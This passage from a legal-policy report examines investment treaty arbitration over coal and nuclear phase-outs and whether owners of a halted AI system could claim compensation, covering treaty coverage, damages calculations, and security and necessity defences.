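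Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed in July 2023 that EU law blocked the arbitration. IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued* reports that RWE then withdrew with the Netherlands' consent, and that Uniper had already withdrawn. The tribunal formally ended RWE's case in January 2024. It refused to make RWE pay the Dutch government's costs, according to LexisNexis' *RWE’s €1.4bn ICSID ECT claim against the Netherlands discontinued* (2024).

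The Dutch ban is another national law that survived, in this case against two claims. But the arbitrators never decided whether a coal phase-out breaches the treaty, and that question is still open in Azienda Elettrica Ticinese's case against Germany. Tienhaara and colleagues list further coal claims against Canada and Australia. They also cite their earlier estimate that governments could face claims of up to $340 billion if they cancelled the oil and gas projects that are incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Investors rarely receive the full amount they claim.

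### Does paying owners help or hinder?

Defenders of ISDS start by arguing that its remedy is money, not the repeal of a law. Moehlecke and colleagues call this "breach and pay". Defenders can also argue that the treaties are meant to deter some conduct. If the risk of a claim stops a government from breaking a promise to a company or treating it worse than its competitors, the treaty has succeeded, and it is misleading to count this as chill. Germany's constitutional court found that parts of the country's closure law were unfair in this way.

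Paying owners can also make a closure easier to adopt. Owners who expect fair compensation have less reason to lobby against a bill, delay it in court or frighten their employees and shareholders. In 2000, Germany's utilities accepted the end of nuclear power in return for their electricity allowances, and that deal held until another government reopened it. When parliament offered no compensation in 2011, ten years of litigation followed.

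This is a good argument for compensation, but it doesn't show that foreign investors need arbitration to get it. The utilities made the 2000 deal under German law, and three of the four companies in the 2021 settlement could not use the treaty. Compensation also works best when everyone knows the amount in advance, but under ISDS a government may learn only after years of proceedings whether it owes nothing or several billion.

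Mehranvar wants to end ISDS. In a paper for a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, she argues that governments should terminate their investment treaties by mutual consent, which would also cancel the sunset clauses. Investors would then rely on national courts and political risk insurance. As a last resort, their home state could bring a claim against the host state, but only for outright seizure of property without adequate compensation or for the most serious denials of justice by its courts. She notes that South Africa, India and Indonesia, among others, have already ended most or all of their treaties that include ISDS, and that 220 economists and legal scholars have urged Colombia to withdraw.

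Vattenfall would have had no international claim under this plan, because Germany never seized its reactors. Its only recourse would have been the constitutional court, which ruled in its favour but could not order anyone to pay. Investors in countries with weaker courts would lose much more. Insurance could fill part of the gap, with the advantage that investors pay for it themselves and know the price when they invest. But insurers may refuse to cover the plants a government is most likely to close.

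Whether investment treaties bring in enough investment to be worth having is also in dispute. Tienhaara and colleagues write that decades of research have failed to show an effect on investment flows. If they are right, governments accept the risk of claims and get little in return. The effect may differ between countries, though, and a company deciding whether to build a power plant has good reason to value a promise it can enforce.

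### Pressure on individual decisions

The clearest recent case of suspected regulatory chill involves Mikhail Fridman, a Russian-Israeli businessman. The EU sanctioned him in February 2022, which froze assets he held through Luxembourg. In 2024 he brought a claim against Luxembourg under a 1989 investment treaty and asked for about 16 billion dollars, more than 20,000 dollars for every resident of the country.

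On 22 September 2026 the EU took him off its sanctions list, and it emerged that Luxembourg had pushed for this. Prime Minister Luc Frieden said his government had first supported keeping the sanctions but had acted to "avert harm to the country". EJIL: Talk!'s *Investment Arbitration as Ransom?* (2026) asks whether Luxembourg would have done the same without the claim, and calls this kind of pressure "administrative chill".

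Other explanations are possible. An EU court had already annulled Fridman's first year on the list for lack of evidence, although later listings stayed in force. France was also seeking the removal of another businessman, which gave Luxembourg a chance to change its position. Still, a prime minister rarely comes so close to saying that a government changed its position to avoid a loss.

Luxembourg's decision is more like Hamburg's than like the nuclear or coal phase-outs. The Luxembourg and Hamburg decisions each concerned one claimant, and neither government needed a vote in its own parliament to give that claimant what it wanted. Changing a general law to satisfy one investor is harder, because the change also affects everyone else the law covers, and the government has to defend it in public.

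## Could the owner of a halted AI system bring such a claim?

The owner of a halted AI system could probably bring a treaty claim if it had built something substantial in the country that ordered the halt, such as a data centre, and its home state had an investment treaty with that country. Many AI companies would fail at least one of these tests. No known treaty claim concerns an AI halt, so lawyers have to reason from treaty texts and from disputes in other industries.

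Much of this reasoning comes from people who earn money from such claims. *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) is a client alert from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that represents investors. In *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026) expect the number of claims to rise. They wrote it for a British research institute and the law firm Cooley, where two of them work. McLaughlin (2023) gives the best scholarly treatment in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, a peer-reviewed article, and calls the present system an "unpredictable legal environment" for disputes about AI.

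### Which AI companies have a treaty

Because the Energy Charter Treaty covers only energy, an AI company needs a general investment treaty between its home state and the state that halts its system. The leading developers are American or Chinese, and their coverage is very uneven:

| Owner's home state | Halting state | Can the company sue under a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Germany, France, Italy, UK | No |
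| United States | Croatia, Poland, Romania and six other EU members | Yes, under bilateral treaties |
| United States | South Korea | Yes, under a free trade agreement with a narrower fair treatment rule |
| United States | India, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | No |
| China | Germany, Netherlands, Sweden | Yes |
| China | UK | Only over the amount of compensation for expropriation |
| China | United States | No |

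Most American investment treaties with European countries date from the 1990s, when the United States wanted to protect its companies in former communist countries. Its treaties with Germany and Italy are older friendship treaties, under which only the governments can bring a case. Quinn Emanuel mentions Microsoft's $15.2 billion investment in the United Arab Emirates, Google's $15 billion commitment in India and a planned xAI facility in Saudi Arabia, but the United States has no investment treaty with any of those three countries. The companies would have to rely on arbitration clauses in their contracts, treaties that cover their subsidiaries in other countries, or pressure from the US government.

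China has treaties with almost every EU country, though some of the older ones offer investors little. Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* points out that the treaty with the UK allows arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. Read literally, that clause would prevent a Chinese company from bringing a claim of unfair treatment, or even asking arbitrators whether an expropriation had happened. Tribunals do not always read such clauses literally. In *Junefield v. Ecuador*, a majority of the arbitrators in 2025 read a similar clause in the China–Ecuador treaty broadly (Du 2026).

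If Germany closed an American-owned and a Chinese-owned data centre on the same day, only the Chinese owner could go to arbitration. In much the same way, Vattenfall could go to arbitration when the 13th Amendment closed Krümmel, but E.ON could not.

The European Commission could also halt an AI system in Europe, because the EU's AI Act lets it order the withdrawal of a general-purpose AI model. The EU is not a party to its members' bilateral treaties, so an investor would probably have to sue whichever member state enforced the order. That state would argue that it had no choice.

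### What the company has to own there

Investment treaties protect investments but not sales. Most define an investment as "every kind of asset" and list examples such as shares, land, licences and intellectual property. If the case goes to ICSID, the claim must also satisfy the ICSID Convention, which uses the word "investment" without defining it. *Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, a study in the ICSID Reports, notes that tribunals disagree on whether the word has a fixed meaning of its own in the Convention. Many tribunals apply the *Salini* test, named after a 2001 case about a Moroccan motorway. Its criteria are a contribution of money or other resources, a certain duration, some risk, and a benefit to the host country's economy.

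A data centre easily qualifies as an investment. Eftekhar (2026), in *Subject-Matter Jurisdiction Issues in AI-Related Investment Treaty Cases*, compares it to a traditional construction project. The owner has spent money on land, buildings and equipment that it cannot easily move, and needs years to earn the money back.

A local subsidiary also qualifies as an investment, because nearly every treaty lists shares as one. But a sales office with twenty staff and rented rooms is a small investment, even if the parent company earns a lot from customers in that country. The parent would have to persuade the arbitrators that its lost revenue belonged to the subsidiary's business, and the state would argue that it came from servers abroad.

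According to Eftekhar, a government contract to run a public service with AI for several years would probably count as well. An operating licence strengthens the case, particularly if the state required the company to install servers before granting it. A licence alone is weaker, since the company may have spent very little to get it.

The model itself is harder to classify. McLaughlin concludes that an AI system can be protected intellectual property, as copyright, a patent or a trade secret, if the law of the host state recognises the right. The status of training data is much less certain. Few legal systems let anyone own data as such, and no published award decides whether data can be an investment. The pending case of *Einarsson v. Canada*, over seismic surveys of the seabed, may settle part of this question. An AI halt raises a more difficult problem, because the order normally does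 not take the intellectual property from the company, which still owns the code and can use it everywhere else.

The investment must also be lawful. A state could argue that the company skipped a required security review, or trained the model on data it had collected illegally in that country. Eftekhar explains that such an objection works only if the company broke a fundamental law when it set up the investment. New AI rules may not meet that standard.

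### A model served from abroad

A company that only sells subscriptions online will usually have no claim. Eftekhar considers a state that bans a general-purpose AI platform with no servers, licence or state contract in the country. The company has committed few resources there, and its subscription fees leave the country unless it reinvests them. He thinks a tribunal would probably see this as cross-border trade.

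Lightfoot and colleagues are more optimistic for investors. They suggest that local users, local revenue or registered intellectual property can help tie a business to a country, and that any substantial "economic impact within the host state likely suffices". They draw on cases such as *Société Générale v. Dominican Republic*, in which the tribunal accepted loans paid out from France as investments in the Dominican Republic. But a loan gives the lender rights against a local borrower for years, while most AI subscribers can cancel at the end of the month. *Apotex v. United States* (2013) is a closer match. A Canadian company had spent money preparing medicines for the American market and meeting American rules, but the tribunal held that it was an exporter, not an investor. If local customers were enough, almost every exporter would be an investor, and the requirement of an investment in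 the country's territory would exclude very little.

Italy has already halted two foreign chatbots in this way. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, and no US treaty would have let the company sue Italy. In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. China and Italy signed an investment treaty in 1985, but the companies behind DeepSeek told the authority that they did not operate in Italy. They said this to avoid European data protection law, but it would also have defeated any argument that they had invested in Italy.

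Even when the developer has no claim, other investors might. If a Canadian pension fund owns the data centre where an American company runs its model, the fund may lose its tenant because of the halt. Its claim would be harder to make because the order was aimed at the tenant and the fund could look for another. Quinn Emanuel notes that lenders, bondholders and indirect owners can sometimes hold protected investments of their own, depending on the treaty. A government that checks only the developer's nationality could therefore miss an investor with a more serious claim.

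### Routing the investment through another country

A company that no treaty protects can sometimes gain protection by holding its investment through a subsidiary in a third country. Tribunals generally accept this if the company does it early enough. Wolters Kluwer advises technology investors to consider doing this, but warns that a restructuring can be abusive if the dispute was already "reasonably foreseeable".

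The leading example is *Philip Morris v. Australia*. The Australian government announced plain packaging for cigarettes in April 2010. Ten months later, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a company in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia, and used that treaty to sue. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights, because Philip Morris had restructured after a specific dispute was foreseeable and mainly to gain access to arbitration.

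An AI company would therefore have to act before a dispute over its system became foreseeable. General talk of regulating AI would probably not make a dispute foreseeable, since governments talk about regulating most industries. A bill to ban a certain class of models probably would, and so would a warning letter from a regulator. Many cases fall between these, and AI companies have weakened their own position by saying publicly that their future systems may be dangerous enough to need stopping. A state could quote those statements to show that the company foresaw a halt.

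Routing a claim through a subsidiary in another country works poorly for American companies in western Europe. Many run their European business from Ireland or the Netherlands, but an Irish or Dutch company that sued Germany would face the intra-EU objection, and EU countries have ended most of the investment treaties between themselves. The American parent would need a holding company outside the EU, for instance in Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates, which both have investment treaties with Germany.

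Some treaties also contain a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets a state refuse protection to an empty holding company or any other company with no real business in its supposed home country.

### When the halt would breach the treaty

An AI owner would face the same tests for expropriation and fair treatment as Vattenfall. The result would depend mainly on how long the halt lasted and what the state had promised.

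A short suspension is very unlikely to be an expropriation, because tribunals expect the loss to be lasting as well as severe. Lightfoot and colleagues think a week-long block of social media, such as the one in Sri Lanka in 2019, might not be enough, but a prolonged block with no apparent public purpose could be. McLaughlin thinks permanently banning a company that has already set up in the country would probably meet the test of substantial deprivation, though a tribunal might still excuse the state because of its reasons for the ban.

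Most treaties protect an investment only once it exists, so a government that refuses permission for a planned AI system seldom risks a claim. It risks a large one if it grants permission and then changes its mind after the company has built the system.

*Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026) suggests that a company which invested when a country had no AI law might complain of unfair treatment when strict rules arrive. That seems optimistic. McLaughlin expects such claims to fail unless the state made a specific commitment, because AI regulation is at an early stage and nobody can reasonably expect it to stay the same. He also notes that political speeches seldom count as promises. But governments that want data centres do make specific commitments. A signed fifteen-year agreement on tax, electricity or operating permits would help the owner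 much as the electricity volumes of 2002 helped Vattenfall.

The company's conduct matters too. In *Genin v. Estonia* (2001), a bank lost its licence after it failed to tell the regulator who owned its parent company, and the tribunal took this into account when it rejected the claim. An AI developer that hid test results from a safety regulator would be in a similar position.

### A state that halts its own developer

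A company cannot use an investment treaty against its own state. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. Anthropic had no treaty claim against the United States and could turn only to American law. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but the main export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review.

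Foreign shareholders are a possible exception. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has invested in Anthropic, and the free trade agreement between Singapore and the United States lets investors sue. A minority shareholder can sometimes claim for the fall in the value of its shares. But a 19-day withdrawal would hardly have reduced the company's value, and the fund would have had to show that the order was unfair as well as costly. Anthropic's foreign customers would have had no claim, because buying a service from an American company is not an investment in the United States.

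A domestic developer might also try to qualify as a foreign investor. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), most of the arbitrators allowed a Lithuanian company to sue Ukraine even though Ukrainians owned 99% of it. The presiding arbitrator disagreed so strongly that he resigned. Denial-of-benefits clauses in modern American treaties largely prevent this, and a developer that moved abroad after a halt would face the same objection as Philip Morris.

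The United States and China are home to most of the companies that train the most advanced models. Each can stop its own developers without facing a treaty claim from them. Each can also ban the other's developers without facing one, because the two countries have no investment treaty with each other. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the lack of a treaty is one reason TikTok, which had a Chinese owner, fought its American ban in American courts. The treaty risk falls mainly on other countries, especially those that host foreign data centres.

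National law can still make a state pay. In June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the telecoms operator TDC NET about US$12 million for having to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its network. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (Xu, 2026) reports that the court thought the removal went beyond ordinary regulation. TDC NET is a Danish company, so it won compensation from its own government without any treaty.

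### Claims over foreign technology so far

Lightfoot and colleagues list 14 investment disputes in the technology sector since 2003. Most concern broken or expired contracts, and none concerns an AI halt. The closest comparisons, including some from other sources, involve a government that shut a foreign company out of a market or took control away from it:

| Investor and state | What the state did | Last reported status |
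|---|---|---|
| Uber, Colombia | Ordered its ride-hailing app to stop | Threatened a claim in 2019; a Colombian court revoked the order; no claim registered |
| Huawei, Sweden | Excluded it from 5G networks | Pending in early 2026 |
| Wang Jing and others, Ukraine | Froze their shares in an aerospace company | Pending in early 2026 |
| Investors in Coupang, South Korea | Took action against the online retailer after a data breach | Gave notice of a claim in January 2026 |
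| Wingtech, Netherlands | Took control of decisions at its chipmaker, Nexperia | Gave notice in October 2025; reports differ on whether arbitration has begun |
| Investors in Devas, India | Cancelled a satellite contract | Two tribunals awarded damages |

Nexperia is the most useful of these cases for AI, because the Dutch government acted quickly, on security grounds, against a foreign owner of advanced technology. On 30 September 2025 it took powers over the company to stop its Chinese owner, Wingtech, from moving technology and production to China. Wingtech gave formal notice of a dispute two weeks later, which started a six-month negotiation period. The government suspended its order on 19 November. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* links the suspension to assurances that China would lift its export restrictions on the company's chips.

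That did not end the dispute. A Dutch court had separately imposed measures on Nexperia, and it added new restrictions on Wingtech in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech puts its losses at more than $8 billion, but Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that legal experts doubt it will recover the full amount. *A Crash Foretold* says that Wingtech reportedly filed for arbitration, but The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure*, from May 2026, describes the treaty claim as a future step.

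The Dutch suspension looks a little like the regulatory chill in Hamburg and Luxembourg, but China's export restrictions, which were hurting European factories at the time, probably mattered far more than the treaty. A state that halts an AI system from a powerful country may likewise worry more about retaliation than about arbitration.

Some governments pay to avoid a dispute. When the UK removed the Chinese state company CGN from the Sizewell C nuclear project in 2022, it paid about 100 million pounds, which may have avoided an unlawful expropriation, according to Wolters Kluwer.

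### What a halt would cost

Suppose a foreign company spends 2 billion euros on a data centre for its own AI system and expects a cash flow of 600 million a year for five years, after which the equipment is worthless. The government halts the system on the day it opens. Using the same discounting method as for Krümmel, and assuming that the money arrives at the end of each year, the project was worth:

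value = 600 million × (1 − (1 + r)^−5) ÷ r

A discount rate (*r*) of 12% might suit a data centre with reliable customers on long contracts. Investors want a rate closer to 25% from a risky technology business whose product a competitor could overtake.

| Order | Loss at 12% | Loss at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month suspension, lost earnings never recovered | €268 million | €240 million |
| Six-month suspension, all earnings arrive half a year late | €119 million | €170 million |
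| Permanent ban on the opening day | €2,163 million | €1,614 million |
| Permanent ban after three years | €1,014 million | €864 million |

A six-month suspension costs about an eighth of the project's value at 12%, which is far too little to count as an expropriation, so the owner would have to show unfair treatment instead. The figures assume that the owner's costs stop when its income does. If it still has to pay for staff and electricity contracts, the loss is larger.

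At a 25% discount rate, the project was worth less than the 2 billion euros the company had just spent on it, so the company would ask for its money back instead of its lost profits. Tribunals often prefer this for a business with no record of earnings. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), for example, the tribunal based damages on what the investor had spent, because its landfill had never operated. The government would reply that it should not have to rescue the owner from a bad investment. The owner could reasonably answer that its decision to invest is evidence for a lower rate, because these cash flows return only about 15% a year and a company that needed 25% would probably not have built the data centre.

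The owner's loss also depends on what else it can do with the building. Krümmel could only generate nuclear electricity, whereas a data centre can run other software. If the order covers one AI model and the owner can rent out the computers for 250 million euros a year, the loss from a permanent ban falls to about 1.26 billion euros at 12%, or 0.94 billion at 25%. The owner would also lose only 58% of the project's value, which makes it much harder to call the ban an expropriation. A government therefore faces less risk from a claim if it halts a model but leaves the hardware alone than if it closes the site.

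The short life of AI systems reduces the total claim, but each month of delay destroys a larger share of the asset's value. A new reactor earning the same 600 million a year for 32 years, the life assumed in the German phase-out deal, would be worth about 4.9 billion euros at a rate of 12%. Losing its first six months would cost less than 6% of that. A single model may earn money for far less time than the data centre that runs it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. If a model earns 600 million a year for two years, a six-month suspension destroys more than a quarter of its value, and an eighteen-month suspension would leave less than a quarter. A tribunal could reasonably consider the asset's life when judging how lasting a halt is, but no tribunal has yet had to decide this for an AI model.

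An AI company also cannot save its lost months for later, as Krümmel's owners could with their unused electricity volumes. A model that is off the market for six months faces newer competitors when it returns, so the first row of the table is usually more realistic than the second.

Arbitration is also very slow for this industry. Vattenfall's case ran for more than nine years, almost twice the expected life of the hypothetical data centre. Interest would make up for some of the delay, since at 4% a claim of 2.16 billion euros would grow to about 3.1 billion over nine years. But no award made that late could put the system back on the market. Uber's experience in Colombia suggests that a company that wanted to switch its system back on would do better to go to a national court or negotiate.

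## When would a state escape paying for an AI halt?

A state would have the best chance of paying nothing if it briefly suspended every system with the same fault after a serious incident. A precautionary ban on a whole class of systems is riskier. If the state bans only one country's systems, whether it must pay depends mostly on the security wording in its treaty with that country.

McLaughlin notes that the vast majority of investment treaties contain no exceptions for public policy. Under those treaties, a government would have to argue either that the halt did not breach the treaty or that an emergency excused the breach.

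### Public welfare regulation

*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* is the best-known modern test of the police powers doctrine, which lets a state regulate for public welfare without paying compensation. Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single variety, to stop companies suggesting that some versions were safer, and required health warnings covering 80% of the packet. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected every claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs, according to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*.

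Uruguay did not have to prove how much either rule had reduced smoking. IPKat (2016) quotes the arbitrators' finding that it was enough for the rules to have the goal of reducing smoking and be "capable of contributing to its achievement". On the claim of unfair treatment, the majority also gave Uruguay a "margin of appreciation", or room to make its own judgment about public health.

An AI regulator could use both points, but Philip Morris still had a profitable cigarette business in Uruguay, while a permanent ban might leave an AI owner with almost nothing. One of the arbitrators, Born (2016), in *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion*, accepted almost all of the award but considered the single-variety rule arbitrary, because no other country had one and Uruguay had hardly studied it. The first government to ban a type of AI system could expect the same criticism.

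The doctrine is also mainly a defence against expropriation claims. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), about a ban on mining in high-altitude wetlands, most of the arbitrators accepted that the ban was legitimate regulation and not an expropriation. A different majority still found that Colombia had treated Eco Oro, a Canadian company, unfairly because it kept changing its position for years on where mining was allowed.

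### Security clauses

If a measure falls under a treaty's essential security exception, the treaty does not protect investors against it. Some of these exceptions are self-judging, meaning the state itself decides whether its measure is necessary. The arbitrators in *Devas v. India* held that an exception is self-judging only if the treaty expressly gives the state this discretion (quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Investment Arbitrators Weigh In on GATT Article XXI*, 2018). Their example was the GATT, the main agreement on trade in goods, whose exception covers action a state "considers necessary".

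*Devas* was one of two treaty cases about the same cancelled contract. In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite spectrum to the Indian company Devas for fast internet. In February 2011 a cabinet committee cited security needs, and Antrix ended the contract. Devas's three Mauritian shareholders brought *Devas*, which IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) describes. Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, brought the other case under India's treaty with Germany.

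Neither treaty's security clause was self-judging, but the two tribunals reached different results. The *Devas* tribunal attributed 60% of the cancellation to India's security interests and reduced the damages accordingly (White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*). The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal rejected the defence completely and found that India had breached its duty of fair and equitable treatment (IISD's *India found in breach of BIT with Germany by UNCITRAL tribunal*). Before interest, Devas's Mauritian shareholders won about $111 million and Deutsche Telekom about $93 million.

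The treaties' wording explains part of the difference. The Mauritian treaty covered measures "directed to" protecting essential security, while the German one covered them only "to the extent necessary". In the Deutsche Telekom award, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the arbitrators asked whether the cancellation was mainly meant to protect essential security and was objectively required to do so, given any reasonable alternatives. They accepted that India deserved some deference and did not have to prove that cancelling was the only way. But the interest had to concern the core of state security, which is a stricter test than public interest.

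India's evidence was weak. Its armed forces had been asking for years for more spectrum, but according to the minutes of a December 2009 meeting, they had agreed to look for other ways to meet their needs. India produced nothing to show what they had found. Nobody from that meeting or the defence ministry testified, and one of India's witnesses said the retired head of the space agency had not appeared because he was very busy.

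This definition would probably cover an AI model that could help someone disable a power grid or build a biological weapon, but not one that gives bad financial advice. McLaughlin notes that some scholars would limit essential security to military matters. That would exclude AI that people use to stir up political unrest.

A few self-judging clauses leave arbitrators almost nothing to review. Under the free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, a tribunal must find that the security exception applies once a state invokes it. South Korea could therefore halt an American-owned AI system on security grounds with little risk of an award. Clauses copied from trade law protect states less, because they cover only certain situations, such as an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held that it could check whether such an emergency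 existed.

### Huawei v. Sweden

In the pending case *Huawei v. Sweden*, Huawei is challenging a security measure under a treaty that has no security clause. It complains that Sweden's telecoms regulator banned its equipment from new 5G networks and required operators to remove it from older ones by 2025. Huawei claims 5.2 billion Swedish kronor (about 569 million dollars) for indirect expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination.

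The hearing ended on 5 December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). UNCTAD's *Sweden*, which lists claims involving the country and its investors, still showed the case as pending at the end of August 2026.

The Conversation's *How Chinese companies are challenging national security decisions* notes that the treaty between China and Sweden does not expressly allow a state to exclude investors for security reasons, but still expects Huawei to find it hard to win its claim. Sweden can argue that a security measure is neither arbitrary nor unfair if the threat is real. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024), the arbitrators treated the deference they owe Sweden as a question of international law, not EU law. If they reach an award, it will probably be the closest precedent for a ban on one country's AI systems.

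### Necessity in an emergency

Under customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, a state can plead necessity to excuse a breach. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, the state must face a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, its measure must be the only way to protect that interest, and the measure must not seriously damage another essential interest. The state also loses the defence if it contributed to the emergency.

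The main cases come from Argentina's economic collapse of 2001 and 2002, when the government froze gas tariffs and converted dollar obligations into pesos. American investors sued under a treaty with a security clause that was not self-judging, and Argentina relied on both the clause and customary law. The tribunals disagreed about the same crisis:

| Case | Did the emergency excuse Argentina? | Damages | Attempt to annul the award |
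|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS* (2005) | No | $133 million | Mostly failed |
| *LG&E* (2006) | Yes, for about 17 months | $57 million for the remaining period | Dropped |
| *Enron* (2007) | No | $106 million | Succeeded in 2010 |
| *Sempra* (2007) | No | $128 million | Succeeded in 2010 |
| *Continental Casualty* (2008) | Yes, for most measures | $2.8 million | Failed |

Several of these tribunals treated the clause and the customary rule as the same test. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal later treated them as separate tests and noted that the customary rule is stricter. Even a state that successfully pleads necessity may have to compensate the investor for its loss, because the customary rule leaves that question open.

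Necessity is a weak defence for a precautionary AI ban. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that ecological dangers justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube. The judges accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is certain to happen, and they found that Hungary's peril was not certain. Few experts would call an AI disaster certain. A government that had licensed the system and subsidised its data centre might also have contributed to the danger, which can defeat a plea of necessity.

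### Exceptions copied from trade law

Some treaties, especially Canadian ones, contain general exceptions modelled on WTO rules. These exceptions typically allow measures "necessary" to protect life or health, provided the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on investment. McLaughlin cites a human rights judgment in which "necessary" means something between indispensable and merely desirable. The tribunal in *Continental Casualty* asked whether a less restrictive measure would have worked equally well.

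These exceptions may not free a state from paying compensation. In a trade dispute, a state that loses is supposed to withdraw its measure, so a successful exception lets it keep the measure. In an investment dispute, the state can usually keep the measure anyway and needs the exception to remove the duty to pay. The majority in *Eco Oro* held that the exception did not remove that duty, although both Canada and Colombia disagreed. The tribunal awarded nothing in 2024 because the company had not proved its loss. In *Deutsche Telekom v. India*, by contrast, the tribunal reasoned that the security clause removed every obligation in the treaty, including compensation.

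A treaty's list of exceptions can weaken a state's other defences. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), the tribunal treated the list as complete and refused to add the police powers doctrine to it.

### Three AI halts

Suppose a government halts a foreign-owned system that a treaty protects. In one version, it imposes a two-month suspension on every system with a certain fault after a serious incident. In another, parliament permanently bans a class of very capable systems before any of them has caused harm. In a third, the government bans systems from one country because it distrusts that country's government.

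| Defence | Suspension after an incident | Ban on a class, no incident | Ban on one country's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare regulation | Strong | Fairly strong, unless the state made promises | Weak, unless foreign control is the danger |
| Security clause that arbitrators review | Good if the incident threatened core security | Depends on the evidence and alternatives | Possible with good evidence |
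| Fully self-judging security clause | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong |
| Customary necessity | Possible in a real emergency | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Trade-style general exception | Good, but the state may still have to pay | Uncertain | Weak |

The suspension is safest for the state because it hardly needs a defence. The owner gets its system back, so the state has not expropriated it, and the state can document the incident as its reason for acting. The state can also rebut a claim of discrimination because the order covers every system with the fault. It would lose much of this advantage if it kept renewing the order without new evidence, since a tribunal could treat six suspensions in a row as one long ban.

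The class ban destroys far more value, but it is easier to defend than it may seem. Lightfoot and colleagues, who mostly write from the investor's side, think claims would probably fail where a state restricts AI because of untested risks to security or life. The state would need to explain why licensing, monitoring or limits on access would not have been enough. Its case would be much weaker if it had recently invited the owner to build.

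A country-specific ban may be good security policy, but it invites a discrimination claim because it singles out a nationality. The state would have to argue that the foreign owner is not comparable to local ones. White & Case note that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and that American law can make companies hand over data they hold abroad. In June 2025 Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to stop all operations there for a similar reason, and the company threatened a treaty claim. A government has a reasonable case if it has evidence that a foreign state has this kind of control over the owner, but not if it bans a foreign model on general safety grounds while allowing a domestic model with the same dangerous abilities.

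### When experts disagree about the risk

A tribunal would hear experts from both sides but would probably avoid deciding which of them was right about AI. In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), the arbitrators asked whether Canada's specialised agency had reviewed the pesticide lindane in good faith. They declined to judge whether the agency's science was correct, and rejected the manufacturer's claims. The tribunal in *Philip Morris* relied on submissions from the World Health Organization and on an international treaty on tobacco control.

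AI regulators have less to rely on. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts with the backing of about 30 governments, summarises the evidence but does not recommend particular bans. McLaughlin doubts that arbitrators are qualified to compare AI rules, and wants treaties to provide for expert witnesses and submissions from outside organisations.

Proportionality would be especially hard to judge. Suppose a class of systems might cause 100 billion euros of damage, and banning it would cost the owners 2 billion. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the ban prevents an expected loss of 100 million and looks excessive. If the chance is 10%, it prevents an expected loss of 10 billion and looks proportionate. AI experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least this much, and three arbitrators have no good way to choose between them.

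Arbitrators would probably look at how the government made its decision. A government that asked opposing experts, published its reasons and considered milder measures would be in a good position even if its advisers later turned out to be wrong. The owner's conduct would also matter. McLaughlin suggests that arbitrators might be more sympathetic to a company that cannot explain how its system works than to one that refuses to.

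This deference is reasonable because a government usually has to act before the evidence is complete. But it also favors governments that document their decisions well. A regulator could hire the right experts and publish a long report to justify a decision it had already made, and a tribunal might have trouble detecting this.

### What a tribunal can order

Tribunals usually award money, but customary law also allows them to order a state to undo its wrong, and they occasionally do. In *ATA v. Jordan* (2010), the tribunal ordered Jordan to end a court case against a Turkish builder. But many modern treaties limit awards to damages and the return of property, and courts in other countries are required to enforce only the financial part of an ICSID award. A government that refused to switch an AI system back on would face diplomatic pressure and perhaps have to pay more, but no foreign court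 could make it comply.

The owner could also ask for provisional measures, which are temporary orders that protect a party's rights during the case. ICSID tribunals can formally only "recommend" them, but most treat their recommendations as binding. The owner has to show that the matter is urgent and that damages could not repair the harm. In *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2007), the tribunal refused to let an American oil company return to its oilfield because damages would be enough if the company won. Several American treaties forbid tribunals from blocking the measure in dispute.

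An AI owner could argue that its case is different because its model might be obsolete before the award. That is a fair argument for urgency but a less convincing one for irreparable harm, since experts can estimate the lost income. The public danger would also count against restarting a system that the government considers unsafe.

The owner would have a much better chance with a narrower request. A tribunal might well order the state not to delete the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or pass seized source code to a local competitor. Such an order would protect the owner's property without restarting the system.

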